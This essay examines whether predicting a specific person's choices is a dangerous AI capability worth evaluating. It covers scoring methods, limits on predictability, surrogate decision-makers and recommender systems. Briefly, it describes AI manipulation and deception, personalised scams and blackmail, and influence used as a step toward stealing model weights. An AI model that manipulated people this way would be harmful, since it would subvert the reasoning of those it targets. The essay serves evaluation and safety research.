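# Predicting the choices of specific individuals as a dangerous capability to evaluate

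## What it means to predict one person's choices, and why it might be dangerous

Individual choice prediction means forecasting what one particular person will decide, using data about that person. The forecaster may know the person by name or only by a pseudonym such as an account number. Online shops and lenders have long made such forecasts with statistical models. Language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage or answer a question, are a newer tool. A forecaster can prompt a language model, which means putting the person's records and the question into the model's input without changing the model itself. A forecaster can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples, such as many people's records paired with what those people went on to choose.

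Suppose a lender gives a language model a year of a woman's messages and purchases, and asks whether she will accept a loan offer the lender plans to post to her. The lender might want any of four forecasts, and a model that is good at one can be poor at another.

Forecasting the group's average means estimating what share of recipients will apply. In 2003 a South African lender wrote to 53,194 former clients, and 8.5 percent applied before the deadline (8.8 percent of the women and 8.2 percent of the men), according to *What's Advertising Content Worth?* (Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues, 2010). The share who apply is called the base rate, and it is the best estimate of a client's chance of applying when the lender knows nothing else about her.

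Inferring a trait means working out something fairly lasting about the woman, such as that she worries about money. Knowing this isn't enough to predict what she will choose, since some people borrow to relieve that worry and others avoid debt because of it.

Predicting her choice means saying whether she will apply, given her savings and the rent she owes. Behavioural traces, or records of what a person has done, can help a good deal. In the South African mailing, the clients who took a loan had last borrowed about six months earlier on average, compared with nearly eleven months for the rest. The two groups hardly differed by sex, with women making up 49 percent of one and 48 percent of the other.

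Response prediction means forecasting how a person's choice would change if she received a particular message. The South African lender varied its letters at random, so Bertrand and colleagues could measure this for groups. Showing a photograph of a woman instead of a man raised applications by about 0.6 percentage points, roughly as much as a 25 percent cut in the interest rate would have. The estimate was 0.8 points among male clients and 0.3 among female clients, though the effect among women could easily be zero. The gap between the sexes is no larger than its standard error, so even 53,000 letters were too few to show whether men and women respond differently to a photograph. Checking a forecast of how one woman would respond is harder still. The researchers drew on a large psychological literature to design the letters, and by their own account they had only modest success in predicting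 which features would matter.

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests some of these tasks separately, scoring one fine-tuned language model, Chiron, on traits, individual answers and groups. Chiron's trait estimates had an average correlation of 0.39 with people's own questionnaire scores, which accounts for about 15 percent of the variation between people. General-purpose models reached 0.32 to 0.35, and 1 would be perfect agreement. In predicting what individuals had answered or chosen, Chiron's mean accuracy was 0.504, against 0.393 to 0.418 for the general-purpose models. For groups, it predicted the direction of experimental effects correctly about nine times in ten. These scores use different scales, so they don't show which task is easiest. Surveys supply 23 of the 29 domains in the individual test, so it mostly tests withheld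 questionnaire answers, which differ from decisions such as whether to borrow. None of the three scores measures how a message would change one person's choice.

### From data to a changed choice

Using the woman's data to influence her takes more steps than forecasting her choice. The model has to infer what she is like from the data, then predict both what she will choose and how she would respond to various messages. Then a person or the model selects a message and sends it, which may or may not change her choice. The process can fail at any of these steps.

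The data about her may be sparse or wrong. For example, her mother might use the same bank card. The deciding fact, such as a brother's promise to lend her the money, may never have appeared in a message.

The model's description of this woman may be inaccurate. Ye and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that general-purpose models that rate people from text inflate socially desirable traits, rate people too similarly and change their ratings when the prompt is reworded. The models also fall back on demographic stereotypes, which would lead them to describe her as the typical customer of her age and town. A model can forecast her choices directly from her records without writing a description, but the same faults may still affect the forecast, and nobody could spot them by reading.

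A model with a fair picture of a person can still predict the wrong choice. *Words or Deeds?* (2026) had language models forecast whether a person would cooperate or defect in the next round of a game. It compared the effect of adding a statement that the person would cooperate with that of a record showing that the person had cooperated in the previous round. All eight models gave the statement more weight, relative to the past action, than the players' real behaviour warranted. Nobody has shown that this bias carries over to loans, but if it does, a model would give too much weight to a message in which the woman swears never to borrow again, relative to her three earlier loans.

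A lender that correctly predicts a borrower will refuse a loan still doesn't know what would make her accept. A lower rate or a friendlier letter might persuade her, or nothing might. The lender also never finds out how she would have responded to a letter it did not send. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) tests response prediction directly. People talked with chatbots, some of which had hidden aims, and language models then tried to forecast how far each person's belief would move. However, predicting a change in belief is still different from predicting whether someone will sign for a loan.

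Selecting the letter raises different problems. The best letter for her may be the best letter for everybody, in which case her messages and purchases contributed nothing to the choice. The available letters may also all be weak, and the model may decline to write a stronger one.

Last, she has to act. She may leave the letter unopened or talk to a friend who advises against it. In the South African mailing, the woman's photograph produced about one extra application for every 175 letters. An effect that size is useful to a lender with 53,000 addresses, but nearly useless to someone who needs one particular person to say yes.

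### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour through communication. Manipulation is persuasion that works by getting around or weakening the person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses the terms this way. It contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. A letter that states the interest rate and total cost of the loan is rational persuasion. A letter with an invented midnight deadline, timed for the night when the woman has told a friend that she can't sleep for worry, is manipulation. The false deadline is also deception, which the study treats as a special case of manipulation. Coercion is different because it forcibly restricts a person's options.

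Akbulut and colleagues also separate the harm of the process from the harm of the outcome. On their account, the midnight letter wrongs the woman even if she throws it away, because it was meant to subvert her judgement. If she signs and the loan is bad for her, she suffers a further harm.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, sorts most theories into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each has trouble with ordinary cases. Nagging and guilt trips are rarely hidden, and nagging need not involve any falsehood, yet most people would call both manipulative. The smiling photograph on a loan letter is also hard to classify, since it contains no lie and seems to work mainly on intuition. Two evaluators may therefore disagree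 about whether a model manipulated somebody, but they can score its forecast of whether that person applied for the loan without settling the definition.

### How a prediction could serve a misuse

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes a case for personalisation but lists manipulation among its risks. A model that understood someone's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities could tailor its arguments to them, and over a long relationship it could gradually shift what the person wants. This is an argument about what could happen, and how much predicting a person's choices would add to the danger depends on the kind of misuse.

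A fraudster could use predictions about individuals to pick a victim who is likely to pay, choose a story the victim would believe, and judge when to ask for money. Timing matters most in long investment scams, where the fraudster spends weeks posing as a partner or adviser. According to *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), scammers in 2024 were already using chatbots to keep up several such relationships at once. The survey also describes a victim in Hong Kong who lost more than $25 million after a video meeting with a fake version of their company's finance chief. That fraud seems to have relied mainly on impersonation, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone had modelled the victim's choices.

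Someone who wants to put pressure on an official needs a different prediction, which is whether this particular inspector or minister would give in to a threat or a favour, or would report it. A wrong prediction is risky because a failed approach exposes whoever made it. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, expected company heads and ministers to fall for personalised scams regularly. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the related point that influence over one person can be the critical step in other dangers, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Blackmail is closer to coercion than to manipulation, but a blackmailer would also want to predict whether the target would give in or report the threat.

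Exploitative selling may need only part of the chain. If the lender can predict that the woman will accept a loan at a very high rate, it can leave the cheaper one unmentioned and doesn't have to change her mind. With response prediction, it could also choose the time and wording that make her least likely to compare offers. A wrong prediction costs the seller little more than postage.

A political campaign would want to know who is undecided about voting and which message would move them, so that it could contact only those people. FAR.AI's *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* raises the possibility of political actors trying this on hundreds of thousands of social media users, and of terrorist groups using similar methods to radicalise vulnerable people. This is plausible because the messages are cheap. A campaign can use forecasts that are only slightly better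 than the base rate, but a blackmailer needs more accurate ones.

AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and extortion are already happening. But Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of a large expert review, reports that there was still little evidence of AI-generated content manipulating people at scale. The review, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), adds that researchers understand little about how AI manipulation works, partly because ethical limits make realistic experiments difficult.

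### Why anyone would test for it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, and the results inform decisions about safeguards and release. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) makes the case for such tests and distinguishes what a model can do from what it is inclined to do. It lists persuasion and manipulation among nine dangerous capabilities, and its entry on deception includes accurately predicting the effect of a lie on a human, which is a form of response prediction. The paper focuses on harms on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One bad loan does far less harm than that, but predicting individuals' choices could cause harm on that scale if someone applied it to millions of people, or to a few people in critical positions.

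A precursor capability is an ability that a harmful ability depends on and that evaluators can measure before the harmful one appears. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, give the example of a thief who wants to empty a vault and needs to be able to pick locks, and before that to have the tools. The burglary is impossible without the simpler skill, which is why that skill would be worth watching. However, Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* compared precursor tests for another dangerous capability with direct tests of it and found that the precursor results were a poor guide to the direct ones.

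Choice prediction is attractive as a test because researchers can check a forecast against a decision somebody has already made, without manipulating anyone. It is less clear that manipulation depends on this skill. A persuader might succeed without forecasting any particular choice, by sending one good message to everybody or by adjusting to the other person's replies during a conversation. Tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes or wants, might also measure the same skill with less effort. Whether developers should measure individual choice prediction as an early sign of manipulation, and count the result towards the thresholds at which they add safeguards, depends on how well models can do it and on how much a good forecast helps someone who wants to change the choice.

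## How to score a prediction about one person

Suppose 100 people each choose between A and B, and 70 of them choose A. Someone who knows nothing about them can guess A every time and be right for 70 people. A rule that uses only demographic facts, such as age and sex, is right for 74. A language model given each person's messages and purchase records is right for 76. Two weeks later, researchers ask everyone the same question again, and 85 people repeat their first answer, so the test-retest agreement is 85%.

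The model's developer could truthfully say that it predicts 76 percent of individual choices, but the base rate alone gives 70 percent, and the demographic rule raises that to 74. The personalisation gain is the improvement that comes from people's own data, in this case their messages and purchases, and it is only 2 percentage points.

Messages often reveal a person's age and sex, so a model given only the messages would probably gain most of the 4 group points too. Demographic facts are easy to get, so 2 points is a better measure of what the private records add than the apparent 6-point gain over the base rate.

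A margin of two people in 100 is also tiny. If the rule and the model disagree about ten of the 100 and the model is right about six of those ten, coin flips could easily have done as well. At that rate of disagreement, a test would need about 1,000 people for a two-point gain to be twice its standard error.

Raw accuracy is even less informative when nearly everyone chooses the same thing. In the South African loan mailing, only 8.5 percent of clients applied, so a forecast that nobody would apply would have been right 91.5 percent of the time. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) found something similar in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*. They asked 200 patients in a Michigan emergency department what they would want in four hypothetical strokes, then put the same questions to the relative or friend who would decide for each patient. The last column below, calculated from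 the study's counts, shows how often a guesser would be right by always giving the patients' more common answer.

| The choice | Companion matched patient | Always guessing the common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| Drug or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| Drug or a trial that favours whichever treatment is doing better | 49% | 58% |

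The companions did worse than the constant guess every time, even though they knew the patients personally. The guess has a slight advantage because it is the most common answer among the same 200 patients, but it uses no other information about them.

Cohen's kappa, a measure that removes the agreement two people would reach by chance, was only 0.18 for the first choice and slightly below zero for the last. Bryant and colleagues think kappa understates the agreement when almost everyone gives the same answer, and they prefer another measure, which comes out at 0.96 for the first choice. Their preferred measure is reasonable for a hospital that wants to know how often patients would get the treatment they want, but it doesn't help show whether the companion knows anything particular about the patient.

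### Scoring against a baseline

A skill score measures how much of the gap between a baseline and a perfect score the forecaster closes:

skill = (forecaster's score − baseline score) ÷ (perfect score − baseline score)

Zero means no improvement on the baseline, and a negative score means the forecaster did worse.

A perfect score may be out of reach, because people contradict themselves. Some studies therefore divide accuracy by test-retest agreement:

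relative accuracy = accuracy ÷ test-retest agreement

This division is common in work on digital twins, which are language models that receive one person's data and answer as that person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites a set of twins whose accuracy rises from 71.7 percent to about 87.7 percent after the division. The measures for the worked example are as follows.

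| Forecaster | Accuracy | Skill over base rate | Skill over demographic rule | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess A | 70% | 0 | −0.15 | 82% |
| Demographic rule | 74% | 0.13 | 0 | 87% |
| Model with personal data | 76% | 0.20 | 0.08 | 89% |

A relative accuracy of 89 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing A for everybody scores 82 percent on the same measure. A fairer measure subtracts the demographic rule's accuracy (74 percent) from both the model's accuracy (76 percent) and test-retest agreement (85 percent) before dividing. The result is (76 − 74) ÷ (85 − 74), which means the personal data move the model 18 percent of the way from the demographic rule to test-retest agreement.

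When the answer is a number on a scale, researchers often use

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute deviation ÷ range)

where the mean absolute deviation is the average distance between the prediction and the real answer. On a scale from 1 to 7 the range is 6, so predicting 6 for someone who answers 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Respectable scores are easy to get this way. A forecaster who says 4 every time can never score below 0.5, and will average 0.71 if people's answers are spread evenly over the scale. In tests of digital twins by Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, random answers scored 0.629, a model with no personal data 0.734 and a model with each person's answers to over 500 questions 0.748. The skill of the last over the model with no personal data is about 0.05.

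An average can also hide which people the model gets wrong. Most people score near the middle of a personality scale, so a model that always predicts the middle makes small errors on average but large ones for unusual people. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had language models fill in a personality questionnaire from people's social media posts, and evaluated the results separately for people with low, middling and high scores. The models did better near the middle, and their answers were not consistently better with a person's posts than without them. Someone looking for an unusually anxious or trusting victim would be interested in people at the ends of the scale, so a test for misuse should report accuracy for them separately.

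### Scoring probabilities

Accuracy gives the same credit for a 51 percent hunch as for near certainty. The log score uses the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever the person then chose:

log score = ln(probability given to the actual choice), averaged over people

The log score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. Giving A a 70 percent chance for everyone in the worked example scores −0.61. Now suppose a different model gives 50 of the people an 88 percent chance of choosing A and the other 50 a 52 percent chance, and that these chances are right, so 44 of the first 50 and 26 of the others choose A. The model's best guess is still A for everybody, so its accuracy is still 70 percent, and an evaluation that counted only correct guesses would miss the improvement. But its log score is better, at −0.53, and 24 of the 30 people who choose B are in the group given a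 52 percent chance of choosing A. A seller or campaigner with a message for people who choose B could reach most of them at half the cost of contacting everyone.

A forecaster is calibrated if, among the people it gives an 88 percent chance of choosing A, about 88 percent choose A. The log score penalizes overconfidence heavily. A forecaster that gives A 99 percent loses 4.6 points when the person picks B, and one that gives A 100 percent loses infinitely many, so evaluators usually limit how extreme a forecast can be. On average, a forecaster scores best by reporting its actual probabilities.

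But calibration doesn't require any knowledge of individuals. The forecaster who gives everyone 70 percent is perfectly calibrated. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports good calibration both for simulations given only a person's demographics and for simulations given long interviews and surveys, but the skill score was 0.03 for the first and 0.28 for the second. (These used the Brier score, which averages squared errors in the probabilities instead of taking logarithms.) People aren't always calibrated. In the last of the stroke scenarios, the companions rated their certainty of having matched the patient at 7.5 out of 10 on average, but they were right 49 percent of the time.

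### Correlation across people and across questions

Ann would give 1 dollar to a street collector, 5 to a waiter and 9 to a friend in need. Ben would give 2, 6 and 10. A model predicts 1.5, 5.5 and 9.5 for both of them. If the evaluator correlates these predictions with each person's answers separately, the model scores a perfect 1.0 for both. It has learned that people give more to friends than to strangers, but its predictions don't distinguish Ann from Ben.

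The alternative is to take one question at a time and correlate the model's predictions with the actual answers across people. Only this correlation shows whether a model tells people apart. For a question about tipping, it measures whether the people the model expects to tip more do tip more. A model that predicts the same answer for everyone gets no credit, because its predictions don't vary.

The two correlations can differ greatly. When Park and colleagues compared simulations with people's choices in five games played for money, simulations given only demographics had a correlation of 0.56 across games for each person, but an average of 0.04 across people within a game. Much of the 0.56 came from predicting which games lead almost everyone to hand over larger amounts. Correlation across people still needs a baseline, because demographics alone can produce some of it. Peng and colleagues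 found an average correlation across people of 0.20 when predictions used full personal data and about 0.15 when they used only demographics.

Some researchers also correct correlations for unreliable measurement, as *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) does for personality scores. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.81 and the model's answers never vary between runs, a correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.33. As with relative accuracy, the correction also raises the baseline's score, so a fair comparison applies it to both the model and the baseline.

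Correlation across people ignores whether the predictions are too high or too low overall. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic model predicts 3 for both, and a personalised one predicts 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point per person, so they are equally accurate, but only the personalised model ranks the two people correctly. A ranking is enough for a fraudster picking the most likely victims from a long list, but a blackmailer with one target needs an accurate prediction for that person.

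### Why test-retest agreement is not a ceiling

A forecaster can predict a person's answers better than the person's own earlier answers do, because an earlier answer is itself partly a matter of chance. For example, someone might pick A with probability 0.8 and B otherwise, independently each time. They pick A twice with probability 0.64 and B twice with probability 0.04, so their two answers match 68 percent of the time. A forecaster who always guesses A is right 80 percent of the time.

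Someone who picks A over B with probability p each time they are asked will give the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². The best forecast is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, and this is never less than the probability of the same answer twice.

The ceiling in the worked example depends on how the inconsistency is spread across the 100 people. If all of them are equally changeable, 85 percent agreement means that each gives their usual answer about 92 percent of the time, and a perfect forecaster would be right that often. If 70 people never change their answer and the other 30 answer by coin toss, agreement is still 85 percent, but no forecaster can do better than 85 percent. Other mixtures give ceilings between these two.

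This assumes that the two answers are independent and that nobody's inclinations change. Both assumptions can fail. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which inflates the agreement, so the true ceiling could be lower than 85. Others may change their minds during the two weeks, which lowers the agreement without making their first answer any harder to predict. Test-retest agreement is useful to report beside a model's accuracy, but a model can exceed it.

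### How predictable people have turned out to be

*Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) defines "predictability" as the highest accuracy that any algorithm could reach. The best-known estimate for individuals is for predicting where they go. In 2010, Song and colleagues used the phone records of about 45,000 people to identify the phone tower nearest to each person in each hour. They estimated that an algorithm could predict the next hour's tower correctly at most 93 percent of the time.

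They got there through entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. *Urban Mobility* (2022) gives the example of a person who visits one place 270 times and another 30 times. Ignoring the order of the visits, the entropy is 0.47 bits. An equation then converts entropy H and the number of places N into the limit Π:

H = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂ (1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂ (N − 1)

For this person Π is 0.9, the accuracy of always guessing the favourite place. The order of visits can raise this limit. If every tenth visit is to the second place, the entropy falls to zero and the person is completely predictable. Song and colleagues therefore estimated entropy with a compression algorithm, which finds repeated sequences.

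The 93 percent came mostly from people staying where they were. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, used location data from the phones of 604 participants in a study of Copenhagen students. With time slots and areas like those in the 2010 study, guessing that a person would still be in the same place an hour later was right 88 percent of the time. For predicting only where a person would go next, the limit on accuracy fell to about 71 percent, and a simple predictor that named the usual next stop was right 40 percent of the time. People who chose among more places were harder to predict, but how far they travelled made no difference.

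The limits are also in doubt. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) describes a later study that put the limit at 88 percent, though some of its own predictions were more accurate than that. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) argues that the compression method approaches the true entropy so slowly that the limits it yields are wrong. A safer lesson from this work is that a model that predicts someone's choices from their past should have to beat the guess that they will do what they did last time.

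Life outcomes have been much harder to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest with results published in 2020, researchers tried to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds, including school grades, perseverance and material hardship in the household. They used data from a study that had followed more than 4,200 American families since the child's birth. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the organisers received 160 models, from conventional statistics to machine learning, and all of them predicted poorly.

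Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. They also used a standard method to split prediction error into two parts. One part comes from an algorithm failing to learn the average outcome for people with a given record. The other comes from differences in outcome between people with identical records, and no algorithm can remove it without new data. They concluded that researchers should expect unpredictability in many such tasks, even with large datasets and complex algorithms. This is weak evidence about whether a model can predict next week's purchase, because a teenager's grades depend on years of events and on other people. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, points out that six years separated the data from the outcomes.

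Relatives are a better comparison because they know one person well and have to predict a specific choice. When a patient can't communicate, doctors often ask a relative what treatment the patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of how accurate these predictions are. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 hypothetical scenarios, relatives and other chosen surrogates predicted the patient's wishes correctly 68 percent of the time. Surrogates picked by the patient did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy.

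A year later, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared the deputies with a crude rule. The rule predicts that any patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 percent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise doesn't want it. It uses nothing about the individual. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and the deputies 78.4 percent. On average, then, knowing the patient gave the deputies no skill over the rule. They may still have known things about the patient that the rule missed, but lost that advantage through mistakes of their own, such as projecting their own wishes onto the patient.

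Later results have mostly been similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review, found a median agreement of 71 percent between patients and their deputies. But it includes an early study in which deputies who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate, so the finding that talking doesn't help is less settled than the 2006 review suggests. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports that models trained on data from 1,811 Swiss adults predicted with up to 70.6 percent accuracy whether a person would want resuscitation. Even the model that used only demographic data was more accurate than people's own partners. How much skill 70.6 percent represents depends on what share of the sample wanted resuscitation.

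Forecasters may not be able to do much better than these figures. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. If that meant 70 percent of patients would give the same answer when asked a yes-or-no question twice, and the two answers were independent, the best possible forecaster would be right between 70 and 82 percent of the time.

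## How recommender systems predict what each user will choose

The relatives in the treatment studies knew one person well but had seldom seen that person choose between treatments. A recommender system, by contrast, may have a record of thousands of a user's small choices but no description of the user. It combines that record with those of millions of other people to pick the next film, video, post or advertisement to show.

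### Filling in a table

A film recommender's data can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, containing the star ratings that users have given. Most of the table is empty, and the recommender has to estimate the missing ratings. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, released the ratings of 480,189 customers for 17,770 films. About 99 percent of the possible ratings were missing, according to *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009).

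A recommender can make a first estimate of a user's rating for a film from averages alone. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) gives the example of a user called Joe and the film *Titanic*. The average rating over all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 stars above the average film, and Joe rates films 0.3 stars lower than other people do. The estimate is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3, or 3.9 stars. Joe's own ratings are used only to measure how harshly he rates films in general, so a recommender that used only this method would rank films in the same order for everybody.

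Matrix factorisation adds a term for taste. It describes each user and each film by a list of numbers called a vector, usually 20 to 100 numbers long, and predicts

rating = overall average + film's deviation + user's deviation + (user vector · film vector)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, which happen to track romance and action. *Titanic*'s vector is (0.8, 0.3) and Joe's is (−0.5, 0.6), so the last term is −0.40 + 0.18 = −0.22, which lowers his predicted rating from 3.9 to 3.68. Mia is as harsh a critic as Joe, so the averages give her 3.9 too, but her vector is (0.9, −0.2). Her last term is 0.72 − 0.06 = 0.66, which raises her predicted rating to 4.56.

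Nobody enters these numbers by hand. The program starts with arbitrary values, predicts a rating that is already in the table, and adjusts the vectors to reduce the error. If Joe really gave *Titanic* 3 stars, the error (actual minus predicted) is −0.68. Each number in Joe's vector then changes by

step size × (error × film's matching number − penalty × Joe's number)

*Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, by Koren and Bell, reports using a step size of 0.005 and a penalty of 0.02 on the Netflix data. With those values, Joe's romance number moves from −0.5 to about −0.503. The program adjusts the film's numbers in the same way, and it goes through all the known ratings many times. The penalty pulls every number towards zero, which keeps a handful of ratings from producing extreme estimates of someone's tastes.

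The numbers have no labels, but people can sometimes recognise what they measure. Koren and colleagues found that the first number in the Netflix data separated lowbrow comedies and horror films from serious films with strong female leads.

### The Netflix Prize

Netflix released the ratings for a contest and offered $1 million to the first team whose predictions had an error 10 percent lower than those of Netflix's own system. Teams had to predict hidden ratings, which came from the last films each customer had rated. The error measure was the root mean squared error, which squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large misses count for more. A team that included Koren, Bell and Volinsky won after almost three years. Netflix later cancelled a planned second contest over privacy concerns. The first three rows below come from lecture slides by Althoff (2021), and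 the adjusted averages come from Koren.

| Prediction | Error in stars |
|---|---|
| The same average for every rating | 1.130 |
| Each user's average | 1.065 |
| Each film's average | 1.053 |
| Film and user averages, adjusted for changes over time | 0.956 |
| Netflix's own system | 0.951 |
| Adjusted averages plus the number of ratings the user gave that day | 0.928 |
| Score needed for the prize | 0.856 |

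Netflix's commercial system was only slightly more accurate than the adjusted averages, which contain no term for how well a film suits a particular person. Measured in squared error, the averages account for about two-thirds of the improvement from the top of the table to the bottom. Adding the number of ratings a user gave that day made the predictions more accurate than Netflix's system, still without a term for individual taste. Koren's explanation is that people who rate many films in one sitting pick the ones they remember loving or hating.

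Competitors in the contest also knew which films each customer had rated, so their models predicted how highly a customer would rate a film without having to predict whether the customer would choose to rate it. Koren and Bell found that models predicted ratings more accurately when they also used the list of films a customer had rated, regardless of the scores.

### Predicting the next action

Newer recommenders use the order of events in a user's history, which a table of ratings ignores. They predict the next event, such as a click, a purchase or the start of a film, much as a language model predicts the next word in a text. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) explains that this method can handle both main stages of recommendation. In retrieval, the model predicts the next item, which narrows a huge catalogue to a list of candidates.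 In ranking, it predicts what the user would do with each candidate.

*Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya, 2026) describes a model of this kind at Netflix. Its main part has a billion parameters, and Netflix regularly retrains it on about 2 trillion tokens, each representing one event. The measure of accuracy is the mean reciprocal rank. The model scores 1 if the title a person goes on to choose is first on its list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/10 if it is tenth, and so on. The researchers tested models of increasing size and fitted a curve to estimate where the score would level off for three kinds of task. They also measured how much accuracy fell when the predictions were 48 hours old.

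| What the behaviour mainly depends on | Estimated ceiling | Loss after 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term personal taste | 0.31 | 4% at most |
| What the person has been doing recently | 0.60 | 41% |
| Timing, availability and general popularity | about 1 | 18% |

The behaviour that depends most on lasting personal taste is the hardest to predict, while the easiest to predict follows launches and general demand, so a model needs little information about the person. Predictions of short-term engagement lose accuracy so quickly that much of it must come from what the person was doing a few hours earlier. The accuracy ceilings apply to Netflix's current data and training method, and a better method might raise them.

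Netflix then ran the large model in the background for a million users for a week, without changing what they saw. It scored higher than a model whose main part had only 2 million parameters, by 22.5 percent for long-term taste, 11.3 percent for recent engagement and 7.4 percent for timing and popularity. Besides being larger, it had a new training objective and better information about new titles.

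### From probabilities to a feed

A feed has to rank many items, so it needs a score for each. The social network X has published code for its main feed. In that code, a model predicts the probability of several kinds of engagement with each post, and the post's final score is a weighted combination of those probabilities. PPC Land, a trade publication, counts 15 kinds of engagement, including liking a post, replying to it, blocking its author and reporting it.

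Suppose a like is worth 1 point, a reply 10 and a block −50 (these weights are invented). A user has a 10 percent chance of liking post A, a 1 percent chance of replying to it and a 0.1 percent chance of blocking its author. Post A scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. For post B, the chances are 4, 3 and 0.2 percent, so it scores 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.24. The system ranks post B first, though the user will probably do none of these things with either post.

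Companies judge a new recommender mainly by live tests, in which some users get the new system and others keep the old one. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, ran such a test in two feeds with 400 million daily users, using a model that generates recommendations directly. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the model alone matched the company's existing system, and with a second model to select among its outputs, it raised time spent in the two apps by 0.54 and 1.24 percent. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports that a later version raised usage time by 0.37 percent in a week-long test in Brazil. In advertising, the gain in revenue grew from 2.13 to 4.43 percent as the model became about ten times larger, according to *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026). YouTube has launched a recommender adapted from a language model, described in *PLUM* (2025).

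These gains are small partly because the new models were competing with mature systems, and Kuaishou treats even a 0.1 percent change in time spent as statistically significant. But the gains don't measure how much personalisation improved, because time in an app can rise either when a model predicts each user's choices better or when it finds videos that hold everyone's attention. Better predictions on stored data may not measure this either, since they do not necessarily lead to gains with real users, as *GEMs* (2026) notes.

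Recommender systems also predict only a narrow kind of choice, namely whether a user will click on, watch or buy what the company shows them. Someone scrolling through videos decides in a second or two, loses almost nothing by choosing badly, and makes a similar choice again straight away. A woman deciding whether to take out a loan may think about it for a week, and may then borrow from her brother instead, which was not on anyone's list of options.

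### When a prediction changes the choice

The company picks what a user sees and then trains the next model on what the user did. A video the system never shows gets no clicks, so the next model has no evidence that anyone wants it. Changing the recommender can therefore change what people watch on a large scale. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) found that engagement rose in live tests at Kuaishou, but views of videos with little viewing history fell by 44.7 percent in one app and 36.7 percent in the other.

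Since 2020, computer scientists have called this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a loop in which developers fit a model to data, and deploying the model then changes the data. Standard machine learning assumes that the second step doesn't happen. If D(θ) stands for the data that result from deploying model θ, the error that matters is

performative risk of θ = average error of θ on data from D(θ)

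A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it has produced gives the same model back.

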